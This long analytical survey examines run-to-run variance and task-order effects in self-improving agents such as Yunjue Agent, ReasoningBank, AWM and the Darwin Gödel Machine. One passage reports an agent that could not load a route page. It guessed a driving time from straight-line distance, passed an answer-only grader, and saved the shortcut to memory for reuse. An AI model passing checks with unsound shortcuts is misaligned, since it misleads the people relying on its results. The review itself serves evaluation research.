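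Larger batches created tools faster at first, which Li and colleagues interpret as faster discovery of common needs. Duplication may be another reason, because with a batch size of 16 the first sixteen questions all begin without accumulated tools, while with a batch size of 2 the third question can already use whatever the first two produced.

### What the baseline of 40% compares

The four runs with stored tools averaged 49.25%, 9.25 points above the baseline. Under the same assumption about consistency, this difference is three to four times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the full system is probably better on these questions.

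It is less clear that accumulating tools explains the gain. Li and colleagues describe the baseline as having an infinite batch size because its questions share nothing. But a Yunjue Agent with one enormous batch would still have a Manager, a Tool Developer and an Integrator, and would write tools for each question. The baseline has none of these. A fairer control would run the whole system but delete the tool library after every question.

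Newer studies of executable tools are less encouraging. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents that had only Bash, a standard command line, with agents that could also write and keep tools. On tasks where the agents used tools they had written, their average score was not detectably higher than with Bash alone on either of two benchmarks. Reused tools succeeded about as often as freshly written code with Claude Opus 4.8, but less often with GPT-5.5.

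*The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that tools made by a model mainly help models clearly weaker than the one that made them. For stronger models, the effect was small, inconsistent or negative. Codex writes the Yunjue Agent's tools whichever model runs the other roles, so some of the gain over the baseline may come from Codex's coding ability rather than from keeping the tools.

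The success rates of 99% and above measure only whether the calls ran without failing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 222 stored tools from three tool-creating methods and found that 96.8% executed without errors but scored zero on separate tests of the capability they were written for.

### How the library grew

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues first ran the agent from scratch on each of five benchmarks. They then started with the library from HLE and continued through the other four. FinSearchComp contains questions about financial data, and the two xbench sets contain science and web-research questions in Chinese.

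| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, from scratch | Tools made | Accuracy, with HLE library | New tools made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 48.0% | 97 | – | – |
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | 73.5% | 34 | 74.6% | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 391 | 65.0% | 18 | 65.4% | 8 |
| xbench-ScienceQA | 100 | 76.5% | 13 | 80.2% | 0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 59.7% | 16 | 60.6% | 0 |

On HLE, the agent made one tool for every 26 questions on average. The tool library's growth slowed early but picked up between about questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the questions moved from mostly mathematics to social sciences and other subjects. A developer who had stopped at question 1,500 might have concluded that the library was nearly complete. Li and colleagues note that question order affects how the library develops.

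The accuracy gains from starting with the HLE library are small. The largest, 3.7 points, is on a set of 100 questions, where the standard error of a single score is about 4 points. The reduction in new tools is more striking, especially on the two xbench sets, where the agent needed none.

That suggests a practical way to limit divergence, which is to start every copy of an agent with the same mature library. Copies that add nothing to it will keep the same tools, but on DeepSearchQA, where the agent still made 23 tools, two copies could end up with different ones. Li and colleagues propose something similar for other reasons, a "foundation toolset" that an agent would build from a very large range of tasks before deployment. Repeating the process that built a shared library might still produce a different library.

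### The 71% overlap

Li and colleagues compared the tools the agent made for DeepSearchQA from scratch with those it made when it already had the HLE library. They report a 71% overlap. Some tools, such as `read_excel`, matched exactly, while others were variants with similar functions. They conclude that the agent reliably develops the same core capabilities, whatever library it starts with.

Of the paper's results, this comes closest to measuring agreement between learning runs. One strength is that the runs started with different libraries, which is an added cause of divergence. Li and colleagues also removed the tools already in the HLE library from both sets before comparing them, so common tools such as web search don't inflate the figure.

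Because of the removal, the figure also doesn't cover the complete libraries. The run that started with HLE's tools had up to 97 + 23 = 120 tools by the end, compared with 34 in the run from scratch. Even if all 34 had a counterpart among the 120, the Jaccard index would be only 34/120, or 28%. That would mostly reflect the difference in size, so neither percentage alone describes how similar the two agents are.

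The figure also depends on how one matches tools, and tools with similar functions aren't necessarily equivalent. For example, one spreadsheet reader might return the results of formulas, and another the formulas themselves.

With only one run under each condition, the 29% mismatch could be due to chance or to the starting library. Comparing two learning runs that both start from scratch would help separate these causes. If those runs also overlapped by 71%, chance alone could explain the mismatch, and the starting library would seem to make little difference. If they overlapped by 95%, most of the mismatch would come from the starting library.

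Both runs used the same model, prompts and questions, so some agreement is also expected. The overlap could come partly from the model's tendencies, like those Guo and colleagues found in written skills.

### Tool counts for different models

Changing the underlying model changed the size of the library considerably. Li and colleagues give these results for runs from scratch:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
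|---|---|---|---|
| Tools made for DeepSearchQA | 16 | 75 | 47 |
| Accuracy on DeepSearchQA | 74.0% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| Tools made for FinSearchComp | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Accuracy on FinSearchComp | 65.0% | 68.2% | 45.5% |

GPT-5 made more tools than Gemini 3 Pro on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to Gemini 3 Pro relying more on its internal knowledge, while the GPT-5 models take more steps to check their results and so request more tools. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, the number of tools also depended on the model, and GPT-5.5 made fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark. Accuracy did not reliably rise with library size. GPT-5 made by far the most tools on DeepSearchQA but scored lower there than Gemini 3 Pro.

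Li and colleagues report two different sets of DeepSearchQA figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The main results have 34 tools and 73.5% accuracy, while the comparison of models has 16 tools and 74.0%. Both sets are for runs from scratch, and the FinSearchComp figures are the same in both places.

The number 16 may be a copying error, since it is also the number of tools for the similarly named xbench-DeepSearch. The accuracy of 74.0% is less likely to be a mistake, because the project's code page, Yunjue Technology's *Yunjue Agent* (2026), lists a gain of 17.4 points over Gemini 3 Pro's own score of 56.6%, which also gives 74.0%. That accuracy figure may come from an earlier run or an earlier round of grading.

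If the two results come from separate learning runs, they are the most direct evidence of variance in the project. The same system would have made 34 tools in one run and 16 in another, while its accuracy changed by only half a point. GPT-5 made 2.2 times as many tools as Gemini (75 versus 34), which is barely more than the 2.1-fold difference between Gemini's own two figures. In that case, part of the apparent difference between models could be chance. But the published numbers are equally consistent with a clerical error.

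### What "three runs" could mean

Li and colleagues report standard deviations for accuracy over three runs, with a model judging the answers. The agent could have learned from scratch three times or answered the questions three times with one finished library, or the judge could have graded the same answers three times. Only in the first case would the standard deviations measure how much accuracy varies between learning runs.

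The reported values help to narrow this down. One of them is ±0.2 percentage points on a set of 100 questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, every run's score is a whole number of percentage points. Three runs that don't all score the same would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.58, as with scores of 60, 60 and 61, so a value of 0.2 would be impossible.

If each answer is marked right or wrong, an accuracy of 76.5% on 100 questions can't be the average of three scores either, because the nearest possible averages are 76.3% and 76.7%. The scoring may include partial credit or another layer of averaging.

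Even so, ±0.2 is very small for repeated attempts by an agent. In the GAIA tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, two attempts by GPT-5 gave different results on 11% to 19% of questions, depending on the level. On 100 questions, that implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 to 3.1 points, more than ten times the reported ±0.2. Three separate learning runs should differ at least as much, since their tool libraries may differ too.

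Repeated grading is therefore the most likely meaning. The tool counts also fit this reading, because three learning runs would have produced three counts for each benchmark, and the main results give only one. The small ± values probably show that the judge was consistent, and they give little information about whether a second run of the agent would get a similar score.

### Evolutionary generality loss

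To track whether the library has stopped growing, Li and colleagues introduce a measure they call evolutionary generality loss, or EGL:

EGL = 1,000 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)

Here cᵢ is the number of new tools the agent makes for question i, uᵢ is the number of tool calls it makes for that question, and N is the number of questions so far. An agent that has made 50 tools and 5,000 calls has an EGL of 10, or ten new tools per thousand calls. EGL starts high, when the agent has to make almost every tool it uses, and falls as it reuses more of them. Li and colleagues intend it to work like a neural network's training loss, which developers watch to decide when training has settled.

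On HLE, EGL levelled off after about 1,000 questions. To check whether performance had settled too, Li and colleagues saved the library at four points and tested each version on the same 200 questions as in the batch experiment, with tool creation switched off. Accuracy rose clearly between the first version and the one saved after 1,000 questions, then changed little. However, half of the test questions came from HLE, so the later libraries could include tools that the agent had written for those same questions.

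EGL counts all tools and calls since the start, so it responds slowly to new growth. An agent that has made 60 tools in 6,000 calls has an EGL of 10. If it then meets a new subject and makes 20 tools in its next 1,000 calls, it is making tools at twice its previous average rate, but its EGL rises only to 11.4 (1,000 × 80/7,000). This may be why EGL could look stable on HLE even though the library was growing again after question 2,000. Calculating EGL over only the last few hundred questions would show such changes sooner.

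EGL also depends on how often the agent calls its tools, so two agents with identical libraries will have different values if one checks its work more often. It can hide differences between runs too. With a batch size of 8, the agent made more tools and more calls than in any other run, and these two increases partly cancel in the ratio.

The report also gives a mathematical argument for convergence. One of its theorems about the measure assumes that tool creation eventually stops. The limit then follows from the definition. If the agent never makes more than K tools and has made U calls so far, then

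EGL ≤ 1,000 × K / U

and the right-hand side approaches zero as U grows. The assumption does nearly all the work, since whether an agent stops making tools is exactly what a developer would want to find out.

An EGL near zero doesn't show that the agent has stopped creating tools. Suppose the number of tools equals the square root of the number of calls, U. The agent has 100 tools after 10,000 calls and 1,000 after a million, and it never stops adding more. Its EGL is 1,000/√U, which falls from 10 to 1 over the same period and continues towards zero.

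The limit also does not depend on which tools the agent has made. Suppose runs A and B each make 40 tools and then make no more, and the two libraries have no tools in common. Each run has an EGL of 1 after 40,000 calls and 0.1 after 400,000. Both runs satisfy the theorem's assumption, and both values approach zero.

### Later work on the system

Li and colleagues propose "regularization strategies" to make the library evolve deterministically, but they do not name a specific method. In machine learning, regularization usually means a penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting accidental features of its data. For a tool library, it might mean penalizing the agent for each new tool or limiting how far a merge may change an existing one.

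A February 2026 update to the Yunjue Agent report added more analysis of performance, cost and EGL. Yunjue Technology's release history ends later that month with a stable version of the code for reproducing the results. It lists no study of repeated learning runs, and the company's public code page (YunjueTech) shows no successor project.

However, the company has released the code, the evolved tools and full logs of the runs from scratch on all five benchmarks. Other researchers could use the logs to trace which tools the Aggregator grouped and what the Merger changed. They could also repeat one of the smaller benchmarks several times and compare the new libraries with the published one. FinSearchComp would be a reasonable choice because it has only 391 questions, but the agent made 18 tools from scratch on it, enough to reveal differences between libraries.

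## Repeated learning runs and shuffled tasks: the Salesforce study

The Yunjue Agent lacks repeated learning runs, but such runs exist for agents that keep written memories. In the August 2026 Salesforce study, Ye and colleagues ran two learning methods three times per setting and also shuffled the tasks. Scores usually varied more from run to run when the agent had a memory than when it didn't. On one benchmark, shuffling the tasks turned the better method's small gain into a loss.

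The artifacts in the main experiments are workflows and notes that a model reads in its prompt, not executable tools. An additional experiment with the agent framework Letta Code is closer to tool-building because the agent can write skills and edit files.

### Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024; a different team from Voyager's) describes a method, AWM, in which an agent writes down a short procedure, called a workflow, after a success. One example is finding a place by its name on a map website. A workflow consists of a goal and a few steps, and each step describes the page, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces details such as a product's name with placeholders. Every workflow goes into the prompt for every later task, and the agent can build on it. In one run, the steps for finding a place became the first half of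 a workflow for finding its zip code.

The steps include commands such as clicks, but the agent reads them as guidance and decides what to do. Wang and colleagues also tried turning workflows into executable tools, in the form of functions the agent could call. The agent called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks. One weakness was that a function ran all its steps without checking the page between them, so a flight-booking function could fail when the website required a choice among nearby airports.

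*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general advice. After each task, whether the agent succeeded or failed, a model writes up to three notes. For a new task, the harness finds the most similar earlier task and puts its notes into the prompt. A note therefore affects only tasks that resemble its source, while an AWM workflow is always in the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank never merges or deletes notes, so a bad note stays in memory.

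In both original systems, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks. Ye and colleagues found such judges noisy, so they gave the memory writer the true result instead. That choice removes a source of variation that an agent in ordinary use would usually face.

### The benchmarks and the runs

The study used three sets of website tasks:

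- WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, a service for sharing code.
- VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to interpret images.
- SCUBA covers the administration, sales and service sides of customer-management software. Ye and colleagues used 267 of its tasks and left out those that website updates had broken.

GPT-5-mini, at a temperature of 1.0, acted as both the agent and the memory writer. One pass through WebArena without memory cost about $25.

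The score of a learning run is the share of tasks that the agent solved while its memory was still growing, so it reflects both the quality of the memory and luck in carrying out the tasks. Separating the two would require a nested design, in which the agent attempts each task several times within each learning run. Ye and colleagues considered three attempts per task but decided against it because it would have tripled the cost.

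### How much the spread grew

The study compared two learning methods, ReasoningBank and AWM, with the agent without memory in each of the three benchmarks' twelve domains, which gives 24 comparisons. The standard deviation across three runs was higher with the learning method in 17 comparisons (ten for ReasoningBank and seven for AWM), lower in 5 and the same in 2. The table shows the gap between the best and worst runs, in percentage points, for half of the domains.

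| Domain | Tasks | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GitLab | 180 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| WebArena, Map | 109 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, Shopping | 187 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| WebArena, Multisite | 48 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| VisualWebArena, Reddit | 210 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| SCUBA, Admin | 158 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

On GitLab, the best and worst runs were 8 tasks apart without memory and 14 apart with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues explain the larger spread by noting that what an agent writes into memory depends on earlier outcomes and on sampling, so early chance differences can build up.

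However, the 24 comparisons are not independent, because both methods share three baseline runs in each domain. If those runs happened to have similar scores, both methods look unstable by comparison. On SCUBA's Admin tasks, for example, the best and worst baseline runs differed by a single task, which makes AWM's standard deviation look seven times as large as the baseline's.

The study's own figures make it possible to estimate how far apart the baseline runs should have been. A task that the agent solves with probability p has mixed results over three attempts with probability 3p(1 − p), and it adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks solved. If m is the share of tasks with mixed results, N is the number of tasks and the tasks vary independently, then

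variance of the score = m / (3N)

Without memory, 18.3% of GitLab tasks had mixed results. That gives a variance of 0.183 / 540, or a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Ye and colleagues later added three runs for the baseline and for ReasoningBank on WebArena. The next table compares the standard deviations from all six runs with this estimate for four of the domains. The estimates are slightly lower than the formula gives because they match the study's standard deviations, which are calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less.

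| Domain | Expected without memory | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| GitLab | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Reddit | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Multisite | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

ReasoningBank's spread on Shopping and GitLab is larger than chance on individual tasks would explain. On Multisite, its spread is about what an agent without memory should show, and it differs from the baseline's because the baseline varied unusually little, with all six runs ending within one task of each other. ReasoningBank had the larger standard deviation in five of the six WebArena domains. It probably does make runs vary more in this setting, but the increases of 200% or 400% in some domains are due in large part to the baseline's small spread.

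The gap between the best and worst runs also widened in most domains when the number of runs doubled from three to six. For ReasoningBank on Shopping, it grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that three runs may understate the true variability. Some widening is expected from sampling alone, since the gap is normally about 50% wider with six runs than with three.

### Other orders, models and methods

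Memory increases variance less consistently outside the default setting. When Ye and colleagues repeated the WebArena and VisualWebArena experiments with the tasks in two random orders, the standard deviation with memory was above the baseline's in 17 of 36 comparisons and below it in 18. In the main result, it was above the baseline's in 17 of 24. The rises in the shuffled runs were larger than the falls, so the average variance was still higher with memory.

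Whether variance increases also depends on the model. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, using the default task order and one random order, the standard deviation rose in 8 of 12 comparisons for GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for amplification is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. But single runs were unreliable with all three models. The best and worst ReasoningBank runs were 13.2 points apart on Reddit with GPT-OSS-120B and 9.4 points apart on GitLab with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

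The Letta Code experiment used EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office tasks in eight areas such as calendars, email and file storage. After each task, a separate model call received a recording of the agent's work and whether it had succeeded, then edited a folder of files. It could rewrite the agent's standing instructions and add skills or reference documents. The agent could therefore keep something like a tool library, but Ye and colleagues do not report how many of its files, if any, contained executable code.

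Memory lowered the overall success rate slightly, from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. The spread increased in 10 of 16 comparisons, but 16 coin tosses would give 10 or more heads 23% of the time. The largest change was in file storage with GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap between the best and worst results grew from 4.7 to 14.1 points. This experiment is the closest to tool-building, and its results are consistent with memory amplifying run-to-run variance, but it is too small to establish that.

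### Small gains in the default order

In the default order, neither method clearly improved the agent. ReasoningBank raised the WebArena success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%. If memory made no difference, a gap of at least this size would appear in about 23% of such experiments (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. AWM scored slightly below the baseline on all three benchmarks.

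ReasoningBank's average combines larger gains and losses on individual task categories. Over the first three runs, it gained 7.0 points on Shopping and 5.4 on GitLab but lost 4.6 on Map and 6.2 on Multisite.

The original papers reported much larger improvements. On WebArena, Wang and colleagues' AWM raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.5% to 35.5%, and Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%, with the map tasks left out. Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong. That may explain the AWM result, but it fits ReasoningBank less well. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, Ye and colleagues' baseline was 49.0%, close to the original 46.7%, yet ReasoningBank added only 2.0 points instead of 7.2. The two studies used different harnesses and slightly different tasks. Chance may also have contributed, since results for web agents that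 learn have usually come from a single run.

Synapse, an older method that simply shows the agent recordings of earlier tasks, did best on SCUBA. It raised the success rate from 29.7% to 33.2%, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank.

### Shuffling the tasks

The default order follows task number, from lowest to highest, and Ye and colleagues noticed that it also tends to run from easy to hard. On parts of the benchmarks, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after task 150. The benchmark builders may have written simple tasks first and harder ones later.

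Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with two random orders, again with three learning runs each. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
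| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

When the WebArena tasks were shuffled, agents using either method did worse than agents with no memory. On GitLab, ReasoningBank scored 5.4 points above the baseline in the default order, but 8.2 and 7.6 points below it in the two shuffled orders. These differences are several times the standard deviation between runs with the same order, so they are much stronger evidence than the increase in spread. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling.

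For each method, the averages for the two random orders were within about a point of each other. The effect of order therefore seems to come from something specific to the default order rather than from random variation. That may be an easy start, because an agent that succeeds early fills its memory with procedures that work. Wang and colleagues also found that AWM did most of its learning in about the first 40 tasks on WebArena's map website. Two shuffles are too few, though, to show how much random orders differ in general.

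Ye and colleagues report the baseline only for the default task order. An agent without memory should score the same in any order, unless a task changes a website in a way that affects later tasks. Some WebArena tasks do edit content, so a shuffled baseline would have been a useful check.

Shuffling also separates similar tasks, with effects that seem to vary. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that scored 44.1% with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6% when the order was random. The random-order score rose to 41.6% when the system held back recordings until it had five of the same type, then added them to the memory together. This resembles how the Yunjue Agent merges after each evolution batch, except that each group here contains similar tasks.

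The opposite happened in *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which uses memory to predict what an agent will observe next so that the system can work ahead. On simulated household tasks, 42.4% of its predictions were correct when the tasks were shuffled and 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped together. The paper attributes the difference to the wider range of examples that the memory receives early on when tasks are shuffled.

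In these experiments, the memory is still changing while the agent is being scored. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) avoids this by shuffling only the training tasks, then freezing the memory and testing it on a fixed set of programming problems. The results of two existing memory methods still varied noticeably with the training order, so the order had changed the finished memory.

*Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) averages its results over several runs with different random task orders. This gives a fairer average than using one fixed order, but separating the effect of order from that of sampling would also require repeating some of the orders.

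### How a shortcut entered the memory

To find out why memory helped so little, Ye and colleagues read some of the notes that ReasoningBank had produced. One notable strategy in the map tasks was to estimate distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The agent sometimes did this when the website failed to calculate a route.

In one task, the agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page did not load properly, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, assumed typical speeds and answered yes. The grader checked only whether the answer contained "yes", so the agent passed. ReasoningBank then saved a note recommending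 this method whenever a route is unavailable.

Later map tasks resembled this one, so the harness retrieved the note, and the agent used the shortcut more often. Chance determined whether and when the shortcut first appeared, and the earlier it entered the memory, the more often the agent used it afterwards.

This may be one reason the standard deviation on Map rose from 1.3 points to 3.9 with ReasoningBank while the average fell from 53.2% to 48.6%. But Ye and colleagues did not delete the note and repeat the runs, so the size of its effect is unknown. The memory writer had the true result of every task, but this could not keep the shortcut out of memory because the grade covered only the answer, not the method.

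An agent that writes code could have saved the same shortcut as a function. The function would run without errors and return a believable number, so it would probably pass a check that only executes new tools.

### What the instructions left out

Other bad notes came from missing information, which Ye and colleagues call underspecification. The memory writer lacked the information that the agent could act only through a web browser, so it repeatedly recommended using a website's API, an interface for programs. This mistake might not last as long in an executable tool, because a function that called an unavailable API would fail its first test.

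The memory writer also advised the agent to ask the user for confirmation, and this advice appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs. It is sensible in ordinary use, but the test had no user, and Ye and colleagues warn that such notes can leave an agent waiting until its time runs out.

Some tasks were also unclear. In one, the user reported having jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and wrote "show me something that could alleviate the problem". The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop. Instead, it gave medical advice, failed the task, and saved a note about asking patients for more details before advising them.

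In another task, the agent correctly found that a customer had spent nothing on a given day and answered "$0.00". The grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was "0". This led to a note with instructions to look for purchases under other accounts, even though the agent's original finding was correct.

Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer three kinds of information: the grading criteria for the finished task, messages about clicks and inputs that had failed, and clearer instructions that ruled out APIs and requests for confirmation. Each helped a little on its own. Together they raised ReasoningBank's score on WebArena from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random task order and by 1.1 points in the second. The score in the default order stayed about the same.

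According to the study, these changes recovered 31% of the loss. That seems to mean about 2 of the roughly 6 points that the agent lost on average compared with the default order. In both random orders, the agent still scored below the baseline's 54.8%. The improvement may also be hard to reproduce outside a benchmark, because people who give an agent a task rarely supply grading criteria afterwards. Ye and colleagues do not know what caused the rest of the loss.

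### Helpful and harmful histories

Shuffling tasks randomly shows that order matters, but not which earlier tasks help or hurt. *PATH-Bench* controls which tasks come earlier. Its agents all use the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and keep recordings, written memories or skills.

The researchers first measured how tasks affect one another. They took 120 programming tasks and 120 tool-use tasks, showed a model one task as a worked example, and recorded whether this made it better or worse at another. They did this with three models for every pair of tasks within each set, and classified each example's effect as helpful, neutral or harmful by majority vote.

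They then built sequences around a probe, a single task that the agent attempts repeatedly. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory, works through five helpful tasks as a warm-up and attempts the probe again. It then works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In some sequences 70% of these tasks are helpful to the probe, and in others 70% are harmful. The agent saves nothing from the probe itself, so any lasting change in its probe score has to come from the other tasks.

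If w is the probe score after the warm-up and pᵢ is a later probe score, the benchmark defines

forgetting = average of max(0, w − pᵢ)

backward transfer = average of max(0, pᵢ − w)

Forgetting and backward transfer can both be above zero when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of solving the probe. In a quarter of comparisons it will succeed after the warm-up and fail later, which counts as 25 points of forgetting. In another quarter it will fail after the warm-up and succeed later, which counts as 25 points of backward transfer. Averaging repeated runs before comparing them would reduce this problem but not remove it. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer is safer, because it gives the average change since the warm-up and the chance differences cancel out. The table shows this difference for four of the eight agents on the programming tasks.

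| Agent | What it keeps | Change after mostly helpful tasks | Change after mostly harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Recordings of past tasks | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Retrieved past experience | +5.0 | −10.2 |
| AWM | Workflows | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Even with mostly helpful tasks, five of the eight agents had fallen below their warm-up score by the last probes the researchers compared, and with mostly harmful tasks, all eight had. AWM also solved fewer programming tasks overall than the same model without memory, by 4.6 points in the helpful sequences and 5.7 in the harmful ones. On the tool-use tasks, AWM's average was almost the same as without memory, and no agent's probe score moved more than 3.5 points from its warm-up level on average.

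The two columns aren't fully comparable. The published figures imply that HippoRAG-v2 gained 17 points from the warm-up in the harmful sequences and almost nothing in the helpful ones, although both warm-ups were five helpful tasks. The two sets of sequences must have differed in other ways, and the agent had a larger gain to lose in the harmful ones.

A smaller experiment on the programming tasks solves this by using the same probes throughout. The agent attempts a probe, works on five tasks, attempts the probe again, works on five more tasks and attempts the probe a last time. The tasks in each group of five are either all helpful or all harmful.

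All eight agents improved after a helpful group of tasks. When a harmful group came first and a helpful one second, seven of the eight improved at the last probe. When the helpful group came first, five lost some of their gains. The latest tasks generally mattered more than the earlier ones, so two learning runs with different orders could produce very different results mainly because of the tasks each agent did last. The Haversine note shows that an early chance event can also have a lasting effect. This may be because a recent note displaces an older one only when both would occupy the same place in the prompt.

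Task order can also change which agent ranks first. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three seeds each. AWM moved from second place to first in average performance, while Clin, which keeps written causal rules, fell from first to last.

To address this, the researchers put a filter between the memory and the agent. Before each task, a model reads the retrieved material and passes it on unchanged, shortens it or leaves it out, without altering the stored memory. In tests with HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill, the filter reduced forgetting in all twelve combinations of agent, task set and history. AWM's average success on the programming tasks rose by 2.9 points in the helpful sequences and 4.8 in the harmful ones. AutoSkill's fell by 2.2 and 3.3 points, so the filter removed some of the benefit for an agent whose memory was already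 useful.

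## Repeated runs reported by the developers of learning agents

Several developers of learning agents have repeated their own experiments, and they mostly report small differences between runs. This seems to contradict the Salesforce study, in which memory usually made scores vary more. The developers of the five systems compared below rebuilt the agent's artifacts in every run instead of executing one finished set several times, so their results include variation from learning.

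### What the systems learn

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own program, comes closest to an agent that builds its own tools. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, which studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes the code for it. The new version joins an archive if it can still edit code. One such change let the editing tool replace part of a file, where the original tool could only overwrite the whole file.

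*ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses executable artifacts. Its agent answers questions about long conversation histories. The agent's skills are sequences of search operations, such as finding messages that mention a person and then adding similar ones. A model combines ready-made operations into new skills, and a small neural network picks a skill for each question.

Two other systems keep written skills and also train the language model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes successful actions more likely. They are SLIM, from *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the system in *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each run therefore ends with a different model and a different library, and either could cause scores to differ. The last system in the table is MedSkill-E², the method for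 medical agents.

| System | What it learns | Learning runs | What the developers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent's own code, including tools | 3 | All the learning | 40.7% ± 2.3 on coding tasks |
| ERSkill (Chen and colleagues) | Executable search sequences | 5 for each model | All the learning | Standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points |
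| SLIM (Shen and colleagues) | Written skills and the model | 3 for each model | All the learning, from the same 38 skills | 88.0% ± 1.6 and 89.3% ± 1.2 on household tasks |
| Skill1 (Shi and colleagues) | Written skills and the model | 3 | All the learning, from an empty library | 97.5% ± 0.6 on household tasks |
| MedSkill-E² | Written skills | 3 | All the learning, from the same skills | 8, 10 and 10 more tasks solved than with a simple rewrite |

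Results for two other systems are harder to interpret. SkillOps scored 79.5% with each of three seeds. On a test of 200 tasks, an agent that varied as much as the fixed-tool agents on GAIA would get three identical scores less than 1% of the time. The seeds may not have affected the outcome, in which case the three results are effectively one result. Two runs of MMG2Skill differed by 2.14 points on average. If that is an average of absolute differences, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, similar to the figures in the table.

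### How much could be luck in the test

Each reported spread includes luck in the final test, for which a simple formula gives an upper limit. If an agent solves a share p of N tasks, and the tasks vary independently, then repeated executions of the same finished agent have a standard deviation of at most

√(p(1 − p) / N)

The true figure is lower if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others.

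| System and test | Tasks | Reported standard deviation | Upper limit for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 50 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| ERSkill, LoCoMo | 314 | 1.3 and 2.0 | 2.6 |
| ERSkill, LongMemEval | 197 | 3.2 and 2.6 | 3.5 |
| SLIM, ALFWorld | 128 | 1.6 and 1.2 | 2.9 and 2.7 |

Two of the task counts are inferred from the reported results. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used in the repeated runs, but scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50 tasks of their main experiment would give the reported mean and standard deviation. The success rates for SLIM are consistent with a test of 128 tasks.

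Every reported spread is below the limit, so luck in the test could account for all of it. These figures can't show whether some runs learned better artifacts than others.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the best and worst runs probably differed by only two tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system can achieve consistent and reproducible results. On 50 tasks, the fixed-tool coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested would have standard deviations of about 2.2 to 5.7 points, so 2.3 is at the low end of what an agent that learned nothing would show. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. More repeats are difficult because a single run on the other benchmark, SWE-bench, takes about two weeks.

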